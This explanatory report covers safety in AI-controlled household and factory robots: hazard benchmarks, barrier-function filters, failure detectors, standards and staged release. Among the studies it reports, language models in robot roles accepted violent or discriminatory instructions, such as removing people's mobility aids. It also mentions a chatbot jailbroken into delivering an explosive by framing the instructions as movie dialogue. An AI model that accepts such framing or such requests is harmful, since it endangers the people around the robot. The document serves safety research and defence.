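Google DeepMind released its newer planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. The model watches video from the robot's cameras, divides a request into steps and hands each step to a VLA, which moves the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it beat its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models on tests of following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid when someone came close, and resumed work once the area was clear.

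ER 2 was 91.3% accurate on a more general test of finding the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would spill about three tablespoons of boiling water. On another test, ER 2 had to judge how far a task had progressed, and it chose the right fifth of the task 57.4% of the time. These are DeepMind's own measurements, and neither test measures accidents.

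Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a third version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests the planner's decisions while it directs a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four things a good planner should do:

- refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- trigger a protective stop if the hardware fails or a person comes too close
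- keep the VLA from attempting tasks that are impossible or too unfamiliar
- ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear

This is closer to real use than multiple-choice questions about injuries. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that the benchmark tests a model's behaviour and does not certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

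Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including work in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A kitchen with a hot stove and a toddler seems to fit that description.

### Precautions at the right moment

If a robot put an apple on a dirty plate and wiped the plate afterwards, a test that checked only the final scene would pass the robot because the plate would be clean. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks each precaution at the moment it matters. It has 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks. About a quarter of the risks call for a precaution before a particular action, such as cleaning the plate before putting food on it, and the rest call for one afterwards, such as turning off the stove after cooking.

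The model receives images of the scene from five virtual cameras and chooses one of 18 ready-made skills, such as opening something or placing one object on another. The simulator carries out the skill and returns new images. Some hazards become visible only during the task, such as a dirty plate inside a closed cabinet.

Lu and colleagues first gave the models a general reminder to consider hazards. In a second round, they told them to identify the risks and then make a plan that dealt with them:

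| Model | Completed, general reminder | Completed safely, general reminder | Completed, risks first | Completed safely, risks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o broke at least one safety condition in about 58% of the tasks it completed. When it identified the risks first, it completed fewer tasks, but the share completed safely stayed the same. Of these three models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more tasks safely.

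The models were much worse at precautions they had to take in advance. With the general reminder, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 30% of these precautions, compared with 91% of those that came afterwards. A model can work out from a list of its own actions that it should turn off the stove, but it has to look at the scene to find an oil bottle beside the burner. Identifying the risks first raised Gemini's rate for advance precautions from 30% to 63%.

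When the researchers told the models exactly which safety conditions to meet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each met more than 90% of those that applied. Gemini identified 65.7% of risks before it started the task when the visible objects were marked with boxes, up from 47.8% without them. The models therefore had more trouble noticing hazards than planning around them.

These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the test is easier than a real home in some ways. The model uses ready-made skills, so it doesn't have to control an arm, and nothing in the simulation changes unless the robot changes it, whereas in a home a child might walk in partway through a task.

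### Harmful requests

Sometimes the request itself is dangerous. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, tested several highly rated language models in robot roles. The study first came out in June 2024, so the models are more than two years old and several generations behind today's.

Some of the tests followed a method called SayCan, in which a language model helps a robot choose from a list of actions. The robot picks the action with the highest value of:

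$$p(c\mid s,l)\;p(l\mid i)$$

Here $p(l\mid i)$ is the probability the language model assigns to the action described by $l$, given the instruction $i$, and $p(c\mid s,l)$ is the probability that the robot can complete that action from its current state $s$. The formula has no separate term for safety, so the robot can select a harmful action if it fits the instruction and the robot is able to do it.

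Azeem and colleagues assumed that the robot could do everything on the list, so the language model made the choice. They changed only the description of the person. In one test, a factory robot had to decide how far to trust a co-worker, and it labelled "mute" people as untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. Other tests gave the models dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions in ordinary language. Every model failed, accepting requests such as taking away people's mobility aids.

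A robot could take away a wheelchair as gently as it moves any other chair, and so pass a check for collisions or excessive force. To recognise the danger, it has to know what the wheelchair is for. The latest models may well refuse these requests, but someone would have to repeat the study to find out. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose model is safe, it may be better to approve robots only for particular operating conditions.

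### Written rules for robots

The ASIMOV benchmark takes its name from Isaac Asimov, who introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. The first law forbids a robot from harming a person or letting a person come to harm through inaction. In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build the laws into robots because nobody knew how to program rules written in English. Developers can now put such rules in a language model's prompt. Researchers call a set of these rules a constitution.

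Sermanet and colleagues generated constitutions from examples instead of writing every rule by hand:

1. An AI model turns an ordinary scene into one where something could go wrong.
2. It writes instructions that would cause harm there, along with rules that would prevent it.
3. The program combines and summarises the rules from many scenes into a constitution.
4. An automatic process called auto-amending revises the rules. One version uses counterfactual cases, which change the details of a situation to make the right answer harder to find.
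5. The robot's model checks each instruction against the finished constitution.

In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the rule about fire and electricity that this would break, and suggested turning off the stove first.

Auto-amending raised one constitution's agreement with people's judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, outperforming both human-written constitutions and having no constitution. Some of the remaining disagreements may have been harmless, because the benchmark covers preferences as well as injuries.

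Very short constitutions rely more on the model's own judgment. A long, detailed constitution held up better when the underlying model was hostile or compromised, but it can be too prescriptive. Auto-amending tended to make rules more general. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ.

Written rules are useful because a family or a regulator can read and change them, which nobody can do with a neural network's billions of parameters. But a rule about children won't help if the robot mistakes a child under a blanket for a pile of laundry.

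### A safe plan can still go wrong

In DeepMind's tests, ER 2 scored 74.0% when a person steered the robot by following its instructions and 60.0% when a vision-language-action (VLA) model controlled the robot. These figures come from *Gemini Robotics 2*, a summary of the results by the software company eesel AI. The tests measured task performance, not safety, but ER 2 was the planner in both cases. A person can recover from a bad grasp or work out what a vague instruction meant, which a VLA model may fail to do even when the plan is good.

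A warning may also fail to pass from the planner to the policy, for example when π0.5 reduces a request to a short subtask that omits the warning. Adding "carefully" to the subtask wouldn't help if the policy ignores its instructions, as some policies did on LIBERO. A planner that detects danger needs a way to stop the robot without relying on the policy to interpret a warning.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks whether a simulated robot obeys safety rules throughout a task. A robot might put a moka pot on the burner as asked but hit another object on the way. Policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. Many of these violations might be harmless bumps, but success rates alone would not have shown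 them.

Telling a model to be careful isn't always enough either. The same survey describes AI agents that were told to avoid obstacles but knocked them out of place in most attempts. Another team let a leading AI model control a real robot's hand directly, and had to halt the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

### Does judging danger require robot data?

Recognising danger probably requires less robot data than physical skill does. Robot datasets contain few serious accidents, but general-purpose models can learn about them from medical advice, warning labels and news reports. GPT-5, which wasn't built to control robots, scored above 90% on identifying likely injuries in ASIMOV-2.0.

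Adapting that knowledge to a robot's body may not take much data either. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on only 200 extra pictures with physical limits, using examples that showed how to check each object in turn. The model then broke the limits less often than any of the other leading models. However, the researchers made the training and test pictures by the same process, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do with a real camera in an untidy kitchen.

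The knowledge is also more complete for homes than for specialised workplaces. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, concludes that robots in those workplaces need knowledge of the particular field as well as general common sense. Robots also need good sensors and practice to see steam through a dirty lens or hold a pan level, because they can't learn these skills by reading about burns.

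Even a good hazard detector would leave a lot of risk. Suppose a household robot takes 100 actions an hour, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. If the detector catches 90% of the dangerous actions, the robot will still carry out one every 1,000 hours. If one in 100 of those seriously injures someone, there will be one serious injury every 100,000 hours, which is ten times the limit of one per million hours used in the earlier calculations. The detector would have to catch 99% of dangerous actions to meet that limit.

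False alarms make this harder. If the detector also flags 1% of safe actions, it will interrupt the owner needlessly about once an hour, or roughly 110 times for every real danger it catches. A more sensitive detector would catch more dangers but interrupt even more often, and the owner might start approving everything without looking.

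## Can enforced limits protect people in untested situations?

A robot that fails to recognise a danger may still be too slow or too weak to hurt anyone. If a separate controller caps the robot's speed, the cap applies whatever movement the policy commands, even in kitchens the developer never tested. Engineers call this a runtime safeguard, a mechanism outside the policy that limits, corrects or stops the robot while it operates. Runtime safeguards are attractive because a developer can test a simple one thoroughly instead of testing the policy in billions of situations.

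### Speed, force and distance

Collaborative robots, which work beside people in factories with no fence between them, already depend on enforced limits, and safety standards require them. One kind limits the force of a collision. The controller calculates how much torque each joint should need for its current movement and compares this with the torque it measures. If the arm presses against someone's hand, the measured torque exceeds the calculated torque, and the controller stops the arm.

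By then the arm has already hit the hand, so it also has to move slowly. A moving arm has kinetic energy of ½mv², so with an effective mass of 4 kilograms it carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second but only 0.125 joules at 0.25 metres per second.

The harm also depends on what touches the person. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, feels firm when it comes from a flat surface of 10 square centimetres. If the robot is holding a knife with a tip of one square millimetre, the same push produces 1,000 times the pressure.

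A protective stop aims to prevent contact altogether. A laser scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller brakes if it becomes too short. For a robot moving at speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and braking $b$, the stopping distance is:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 1 \times 0.2 + \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.45\ \text{m}$$

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 20 centimetres before the brakes act and another 25 while braking, and stops after 0.7 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.05 metres in that time, so the robot has to start reacting when they are at least 1.5 metres apart. At half the speed, 84 centimetres is enough. In a small kitchen, a robot that needed 1.5 metres of clearance would spend much of its time standing still.

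### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the robot gradually as it approaches a limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method. An engineer first chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For example, $h$ could be the distance to a person minus the smallest distance allowed. The robot must then obey:

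$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer picks. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a robot with 50 centimetres to spare can approach the person at up to 1 metre per second. With 10 centimetres to spare, it can approach at up to 20 centimetres per second, and with nothing to spare it can't approach at all. Even if the robot always approaches as fast as the rule allows, the margin shrinks as $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

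A program called a safety filter applies the rule to each command from the policy:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

The filter looks for the command $u$ that satisfies the rule and is closest to the policy's own command. If the policy's command is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. For example, if the policy's command would move the arm forwards and to the left while a person is standing in front, the filter reduces the forward part and keeps the rest.

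Ames and colleagues give the theorem behind this. If the robot starts in a safe state and always has some available command that satisfies the rule, then any controller that always satisfies the rule, without abrupt jumps in its commands, keeps the robot safe for as long as it runs. The theorem also requires a technical condition on the slope of $h$ at the boundary. It doesn't depend on the quality of the original commands, so it covers a badly trained policy too. If noise pushes the robot slightly over the boundary, the rule drives it back.

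The theorem assumes that the controller knows the robot's state and how each command will change it, including how hard the robot can brake. A robot that approaches as fast as the rule allows has to decelerate at $\alpha$ times its speed. With $\alpha$ at 2 and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is 2 metres per second squared, the most the brakes in the earlier example can deliver. With $\alpha$ at 10, the rule would allow the same speed only 10 centimetres from the limit and then require five times the braking the robot has. The engineer therefore has to account for the brakes, the reaction time and the person's own movement in $h$ or the model. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to cases where the real motion differs from the model, but someone still has to find out how large the difference is.

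### Filters on learned policies

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier to a VLA. Their system, AEGIS, works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the request, looks at the scene and names the object most likely to get in the robot's way.
2. A detector finds that object, and depth cameras measure its shape.
3. A program encloses the object and the robot's gripper in two ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and calculates the distance between them.
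4. A safety filter adjusts the policy's commands to keep the ellipsoids apart.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the object, as long as the system has identified the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the object and the gripper. The proof doesn't cover the forearm, which can still knock over a glass while the gripper reaches past it.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the barrier to the wrist and forearm and made it follow a moving object. These are the results with π0.5 as the policy:

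| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attempts that moved the object by over 1 mm | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Simulated attempts in which the robot both touched and moved it | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Simulated attempts that completed the task without moving it | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Real attempts in which the arm touched it | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Real attempts that completed the task | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

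The filter brings a big improvement without retraining and takes about 2 milliseconds per command. But the theorem guarantees that no collisions will occur, and the simulated robot still disturbed the object in more than a quarter of attempts. With only 16 real-world attempts, the true rate of contact could be from 4% to 46%.

Agarwal explains why the guarantee can fail. The filter only approximates how the forearm will move, updates the object's position every few steps and does not cover the elbow. When no command satisfies all the constraints, the software runs the policy's original command, so the robot loses this protection when it has the fewest safe options. Better cameras would solve only part of this. In one set of tests, giving the filter the object's exact shape and motion reduced collisions from 22.4% to 18.4%.

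The filter can also stop the robot from finishing its task. In tests with stationary objects, the share of attempts that avoided the object but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. The policy plans several movements at once and doesn't account for the filter's changes until its next plan.

One remedy is to apply the constraints while the policy is still generating its movements. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) tested this in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*. They report that the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of attempts and completed 81.6% of tasks on the benchmark that Hu and colleagues built. The completion rate is encouraging for the robot's usefulness, but a collision in about one attempt in six is far from a guarantee of safety.

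### Alarms for failing policies

A failure detector monitors the policy for signs that something is going wrong, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to detect failures from the numbers inside a VLA just before the model turns them into movements. The training data came from successful and failed attempts at many tasks. At each moment, the network takes less than a millisecond to score how likely the attempt is to fail.

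The researchers used ROC-AUC to measure how well the score separated failures from successes, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. SAFE averaged 78 in simulation on tasks the detector wasn't trained on. On a real robot, none of the methods they tried scored above 64 on such tasks.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations or planned movements differ too much from those in the successful runs, so developers don't have to collect examples of every possible failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures use whichever version of the detector did best in each test, so a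 developer choosing one version in advance would probably get lower accuracy.

Both detectors need a threshold for the alarm, and both set it with a method called conformal prediction. A simplified version works like this:

1. Record 99 successful runs and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 10%.
3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 90th.

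If the robot completes one more successful run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%, however the scores are distributed. SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a threshold that changes during the run, because a score that is normal at the end of a task may indicate a problem at the beginning.

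The guarantee limits only false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly while missing every failure.

It also requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the 99 others, and untested situations don't meet that requirement. When Gu and colleagues set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, SAFE's false alarm rate exceeded the chosen rate in three of five sets of tests. In real-robot tests with changes such as a crumpled towel or a new towel colour, some versions of FAIL-Detect flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that some of these successful runs were slow and jerky, so a few of the alarms may have been reasonable. Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but a developer can't collect such runs in a kitchen nobody has visited.

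Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare the detector for change by adding runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the data for training SAFE and setting its threshold. With π0 on a real robot, this raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. However, an alarm that sounded in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. With another policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, and the constant alarm would have scored 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still do badly when the robot meets a kind of change they didn't include.

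These detectors also predict task failure rather than harm, so even a perfect one would raise no alarm if the robot successfully put hot tea within a toddler's reach.

### When stopping is dangerous

Alexander Robey, who led a 2026 *Science Robotics* paper on robot safety, argues in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that shutting down at preset limits was often enough in the past because engineers could foresee most risks. It also worked because a typical factory arm is bolted to the floor, and when someone cuts the power, brakes lock its joints and hold it in place.

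A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If it loses power mid-step, it collapses, and if brakes lock its joints, it can topple. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass falls 80 centimetres releases about 470 joules, more than 200 times the energy of the moving arm in the earlier example. It could kneel or sit down before switching off, but this takes time, power and working balance software. In Figure's humanoid, that software is a learned controller, so the emergency stop would depend on the same kind of learned system it is supposed to protect people from.

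Factories can avoid the problem by keeping people out of reach of a falling robot, as BMW did with its barriers, but a family can't keep that distance in a hallway.

Stopping can also be the wrong choice because of what the robot is holding. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared while carrying soup in a pan 24 centimetres wide, the soup rises about 2.4 centimetres at the front edge, even without sloshing. Braking at a quarter of that rate keeps the rise to 0.6 centimetres but lengthens the stopping distance from 0.45 to 1.2 metres. After stopping, the robot is still holding a hot pan near whoever made it stop. Whether it should stand still, back away or put the pan down depends on the scene, so a safe response again requires the robot to judge the hazard correctly.

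### What the safeguard has to know

A limit acts on what the sensors report. Some limits need very little information and others need almost as much as the policy does:

| Safeguard | What it has to detect |
|---|---|
| Speed limit on each joint | The joint's movement |
| Force limit | The torque in each joint |
| Protective stop | Where people are |
| Barrier around a hazard | Which object is dangerous and where it is |
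| Check on medicines | Which medicine this is and who should take it |

An engineer can test the first two on a workbench, and the results will mostly hold in any home. A protective stop needs testing with people who are crouching, partly hidden or lying under a blanket. A barrier around a hazard needs testing with as many kinds of hazard as a home contains, which brings back the problem the safeguard was meant to avoid. In 6 of 624 simulated attempts, Agarwal's system gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name, so the filter did its calculations correctly but guarded the wrong object.

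The safeguards that are easiest to test, such as limits on speed, force and distance, also fail to prevent many household injuries. A robot can stay within these limits and still hand someone the wrong medicine. Penn Engineering describes a case in which researchers got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as movie dialogue. A robot could make that delivery without exceeding any limit on speed or force.

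Engineers can write barriers for some of these dangers. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a filter by Brunke and colleagues that enforces rules based on what objects are as well as where they are. Such a rule might keep a full cup away from a laptop, but only if someone has thought of the rule and the robot recognises the laptop.

### Do the layers fail together?

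The usual reply is that no single safeguard has to be perfect. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a design in which a fast barrier filter prevents collisions while a slower language model checks the robot's plan against written rules. If three layers each miss 10% of dangers, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 1 danger in 1,000 (0.1³).

That result depends heavily on the assumption that the layers fail independently. Suppose that something, such as steam on the camera, defeats all three layers at once in 1% of dangerous situations. If each layer still misses 10% of dangers overall, the three together now miss about 1.1%, nearly 11 times as many as before.

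There are many reasons to expect a current robot's policy and its safety checks to fail together. In Agarwal's tests on a real arm, the policy and the filter used images from the same external camera. SAFE reads the policy's internal signals, so if the policy mistakes a child for a pile of laundry, the detector may inherit the mistake. A vision-language model that names hazards has probably learned from much the same web images as the VLA it supervises. The *Science Robotics* paper recommends written rules, safety checks at several stages and training data about safety. All three are sensible, but the rules and the training data both act through the robot's AI models, so one misunderstanding could defeat both.

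A developer can make safety layers less likely to fail together by using different kinds of hardware. Torque sensors work in the dark, a laser scanner doesn't rely on the policy's cameras, and padding and weak motors work even if every sensor fails. For collisions, this is a good reason to trust several imperfect layers more than a single one. Picking the wrong medicine is harder to guard against this way, because padding doesn't help and most of the other layers would have to read the same label. A separate barcode scanner could check the bottle, but only if someone had foreseen that the robot would handle medicine.

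Testing the layers together can show whether they fail at the same time, but it takes many more trials than testing each layer alone. By the rule of three, about 30 staged dangers without a miss are enough to show that one layer misses fewer than 10%. Showing directly that three layers together miss fewer than one danger in 1,000 takes about 3,000 staged dangers without a miss, and these would have to include the conditions that make all the layers fail at once.

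## What must be shown before release, and what is learned in use?

A company that has tested its robot and added safeguards must still decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to sell the robot. Laws and safety standards restrict that decision, but most of them assume the manufacturer can describe in advance what the machine will do. That is fairly easy for a robot that only folds laundry, but very hard for one that accepts any request.

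### What do the rules require?

The international standards body ISO covers industrial robots in ISO 10218 and service robots in ISO 13482. It is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), and its AI Act are binding.

| Rules | Status | Use they assume | Learned or changing behaviour |
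|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | An industrial job in a particular installation | No main heading on it |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a final draft of the next awaiting approval in June 2026 | Personal and commercial services | Wrong decisions must not create an unacceptable risk (2014 edition) |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Intended industrial use and foreseeable misuse | Not mentioned in its scope |
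| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Machine must keep to a defined task and space |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | An intended purpose | Developers can have planned changes assessed in advance |

The first part of ISO 10218 treats a robot as an incomplete machine, and ISO (2025) excludes household products from it. An arm's dangers depend on its tool and location, so the second part covers the whole installation from commissioning to decommissioning (ISO, 2025). The engineer who installs a welding robot can therefore assess one job in one place. The contents list in ISO (2025) includes emergency stops, speed limits, stopping distances and a statement of the intended use. According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, the new edition states requirements for reliable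 safety controls that the old one only implied.

ISO 13482 covers home robots. The 2014 edition lets designers deal with wrong autonomous decisions by making them rarer or by limiting the damage. That suits a learned policy reasonably well, but designers would still have to work out which wrong decisions a general-purpose robot might make. The new draft, as ISO describes it, sets requirements for physical contact between people and service robots, and recognises that people of any age or ability may use them. ISO is also working on requirements common to service and industrial robots.

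Neither of these standards fully covers humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, says ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover factories. ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap, but only for workplaces that keep the public out. ISO's published draft excludes household robots, so it won't apply to the risk of a humanoid collapsing in a home.

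The Machinery Regulation has the most detailed requirements for changing behaviour. A manufacturer has to:

1. determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that people's ordinary behaviour makes foreseeable
2. identify the hazards, and estimate how likely and how severe the injuries would be
3. remove hazards through design where possible, then add protective devices, and warn users about whatever risk remains

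For a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from how it intends the machine to change. The control system must keep the machine within "its defined task and movement space". Software that performs a safety function must record its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep those records for a year. Someone must be able to correct the machine at any time.

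"Do whatever the owner asks" hardly defines a task the way "fold the laundry" does. Some of the general requirements are also very strict for a robot with hands. For example, nothing the machine holds may fall, so a robot that drops one cup in a thousand would break the rule if a court read it literally. But where current technology can't meet an objective, the regulation says the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible.

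It is unclear how much of this applies to home robots. The regulation exempts household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a Wi-Fi-connected humanoid that does housework might count as such an appliance. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so the term might not cover a policy that stays fixed between updates. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it. A company that plans to retrain its robot every month could therefore argue that none of the updates qualifies, even though retraining on one task can change how the robot does all the others.

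The EU has postponed the AI Act's additional duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in a product. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the law that postponed these duties, in force since 27 July 2026, also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

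The change was contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German safety-standards body. Supporters wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments of the same machine. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that workers can die if the AI that protects them fails. Much depends on what the Commission writes. Until it does, manufacturers must meet the general safety requirements without harmonised standards for AI in machinery.

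In the United States, a company generally doesn't need the government's approval to sell a new consumer product, including a home robot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission mostly acts after release. A manufacturer has to tell the commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, and the commission can seek a recall. Before release, the company largely decides how much evidence of safety is enough, though its insurers and the threat of lawsuits may influence the decision.

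### A safety case for a laundry robot

A safety case combines the results of a manufacturer's bench tests, simulations and trials into one conclusion about whether the robot is safe. The best model, UL 4600, comes from self-driving cars. The American standards organisation UL first published this voluntary standard for autonomous products in 2020, with Koopman as its main author. It requires the developer to define what counts as safe, argue that the product meets that definition and support each step with evidence. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The standard doesn't set a maximum injury rate or prescribe particular tests, but it lists many hazards and common mistakes for the developer to consider.

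Take a robot with two arms on a heavy base that stands at a table and folds dry clothes. The developer's main claim is that it seriously injures someone less than once per million operating hours in homes. To support that, the developer could make five smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The arms can't hit anyone hard | A separate controller limits speed and force | Measurements with dummy heads and hands, repeated with faulty sensors |
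| The robot can't fall on anyone | The base is heavy and stays still | Tilt tests with a child's weight hanging from one arm |
| The robot won't fold or squeeze a child or a pet | It checks each pile with a camera and a heat sensor | 3,000 piles with a warm doll or toy cat hidden inside |
| The robot does only laundry | It refuses all other requests | Attempts to trick it, and trials with families |
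| The company will notice problems | Robots report hard contacts and rejected piles | Drills in which staff stage a fault and stop the robots |

Splitting up the claim can greatly reduce the testing needed. If the robot finds the doll or cat in all 3,000 piles, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 0.1%. If a child or pet is in the laundry once in 10,000 loads, the robot would miss a child or pet in fewer than one in 10 million loads. Showing this with ordinary laundry would take 30 million loads.

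The saving depends on the dolls being as easy to find as real children and on the figure of one load in 10,000 being right. The company could improve the dolls in its laboratory, but it can learn how often toddlers climb into laundry baskets only from people's homes.

The table also covers only the dangers that someone thought to list. Even if its arms stayed within their speed and force limits, the robot could pull a drawstring tight around a toddler's neck, shake a lighter out of a pocket or stack towels against a heater. The developer can add rows for these dangers, but the list may still be incomplete. The developer could reasonably argue that few serious dangers are missing for a robot that folds cloth at one table, but this would be much harder to argue for a robot that also cooks, carries medicine and lets the dog out.

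UL 4600 deals with part of this gap through monitoring. The developer chooses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. For example, the developer might claim that the robot presses on a person with a force above 50 newtons less than once per 1,000 hours. A hundred robots working three hours a day could complete the 3,000 hours needed to test this claim in ten days, but they would need 27 years to test the claim about serious injuries directly. If hard contacts turn out to be ten times as common as expected, the developer can act before a robot breaks someone's finger.

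A safety case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want the product to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the team that wrote its safety case had missed the hazard, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. This is a good reason to have an independent assessor with enough time and access to find mistakes.

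### Robots need experience to get experience

Skild's Deepak Pathak described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI. Robots that do useful work can produce excellent training data, but they need a lot of data before they can do useful work. Gathering safety evidence poses the same problem. A company could learn how safe its robot is from millions of hours of use in homes, but it needs good reasons to think the robot is safe before putting it there.

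Self-driving cars could gather experience on real streets before they were ready to drive alone because an employee sat behind the wheel, ready to brake. Supervising robots this way in homes would be harder, since few families would want an employee there for years. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in having systems to learn from failures. His company sells data services, so he has an interest in saying this.

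Robot companies have found substitutes for data from robots already at work. Tutor Intelligence, for example, set up 100 robot arms in Massachusetts just to collect data, so that its factory robot, Sonny, could start work with some training. The Spokesman-Review reports that people in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston steer the arms.

Other companies let a person do the customer's work by controlling the robot. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says an operator controls its humanoid, AIR, at the start of every job, so the robot is productive from the first shift. The robot learns from the recordings and typically takes over within a month, while the operator stays available for anything new. AIR's motors are in its torso, and its light arms give way when they touch someone, so protecting people doesn't depend on software. These claims come from a press release, and manufacturers are still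 testing the robot.

Remote help has limits as a safety measure. If the images and commands take 0.2 seconds to travel and the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react, a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres before it responds. The connection can also fail while the robot is holding something hot. Under the Machinery Regulation, a lost wireless connection must not create a hazard, so the robot still needs its own safe response.

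### Widening the use in stages

Companies can combine these methods in a staged release. They start with a narrow task, barriers or volunteers, and people who can take over, then relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates. Here is a possible plan for the laundry robot, assuming that it works three hours a day in each home:

| Stage | Homes and duration | Total hours | Injury rate not ruled out by a clean record |
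|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' homes, adults only, staff in the room | 50 for 60 days | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 hours |
| Customers without small children, remote help | 500 for 200 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| All customers | 10,000 for 100 days | 3 million | 1 in 1 million hours |

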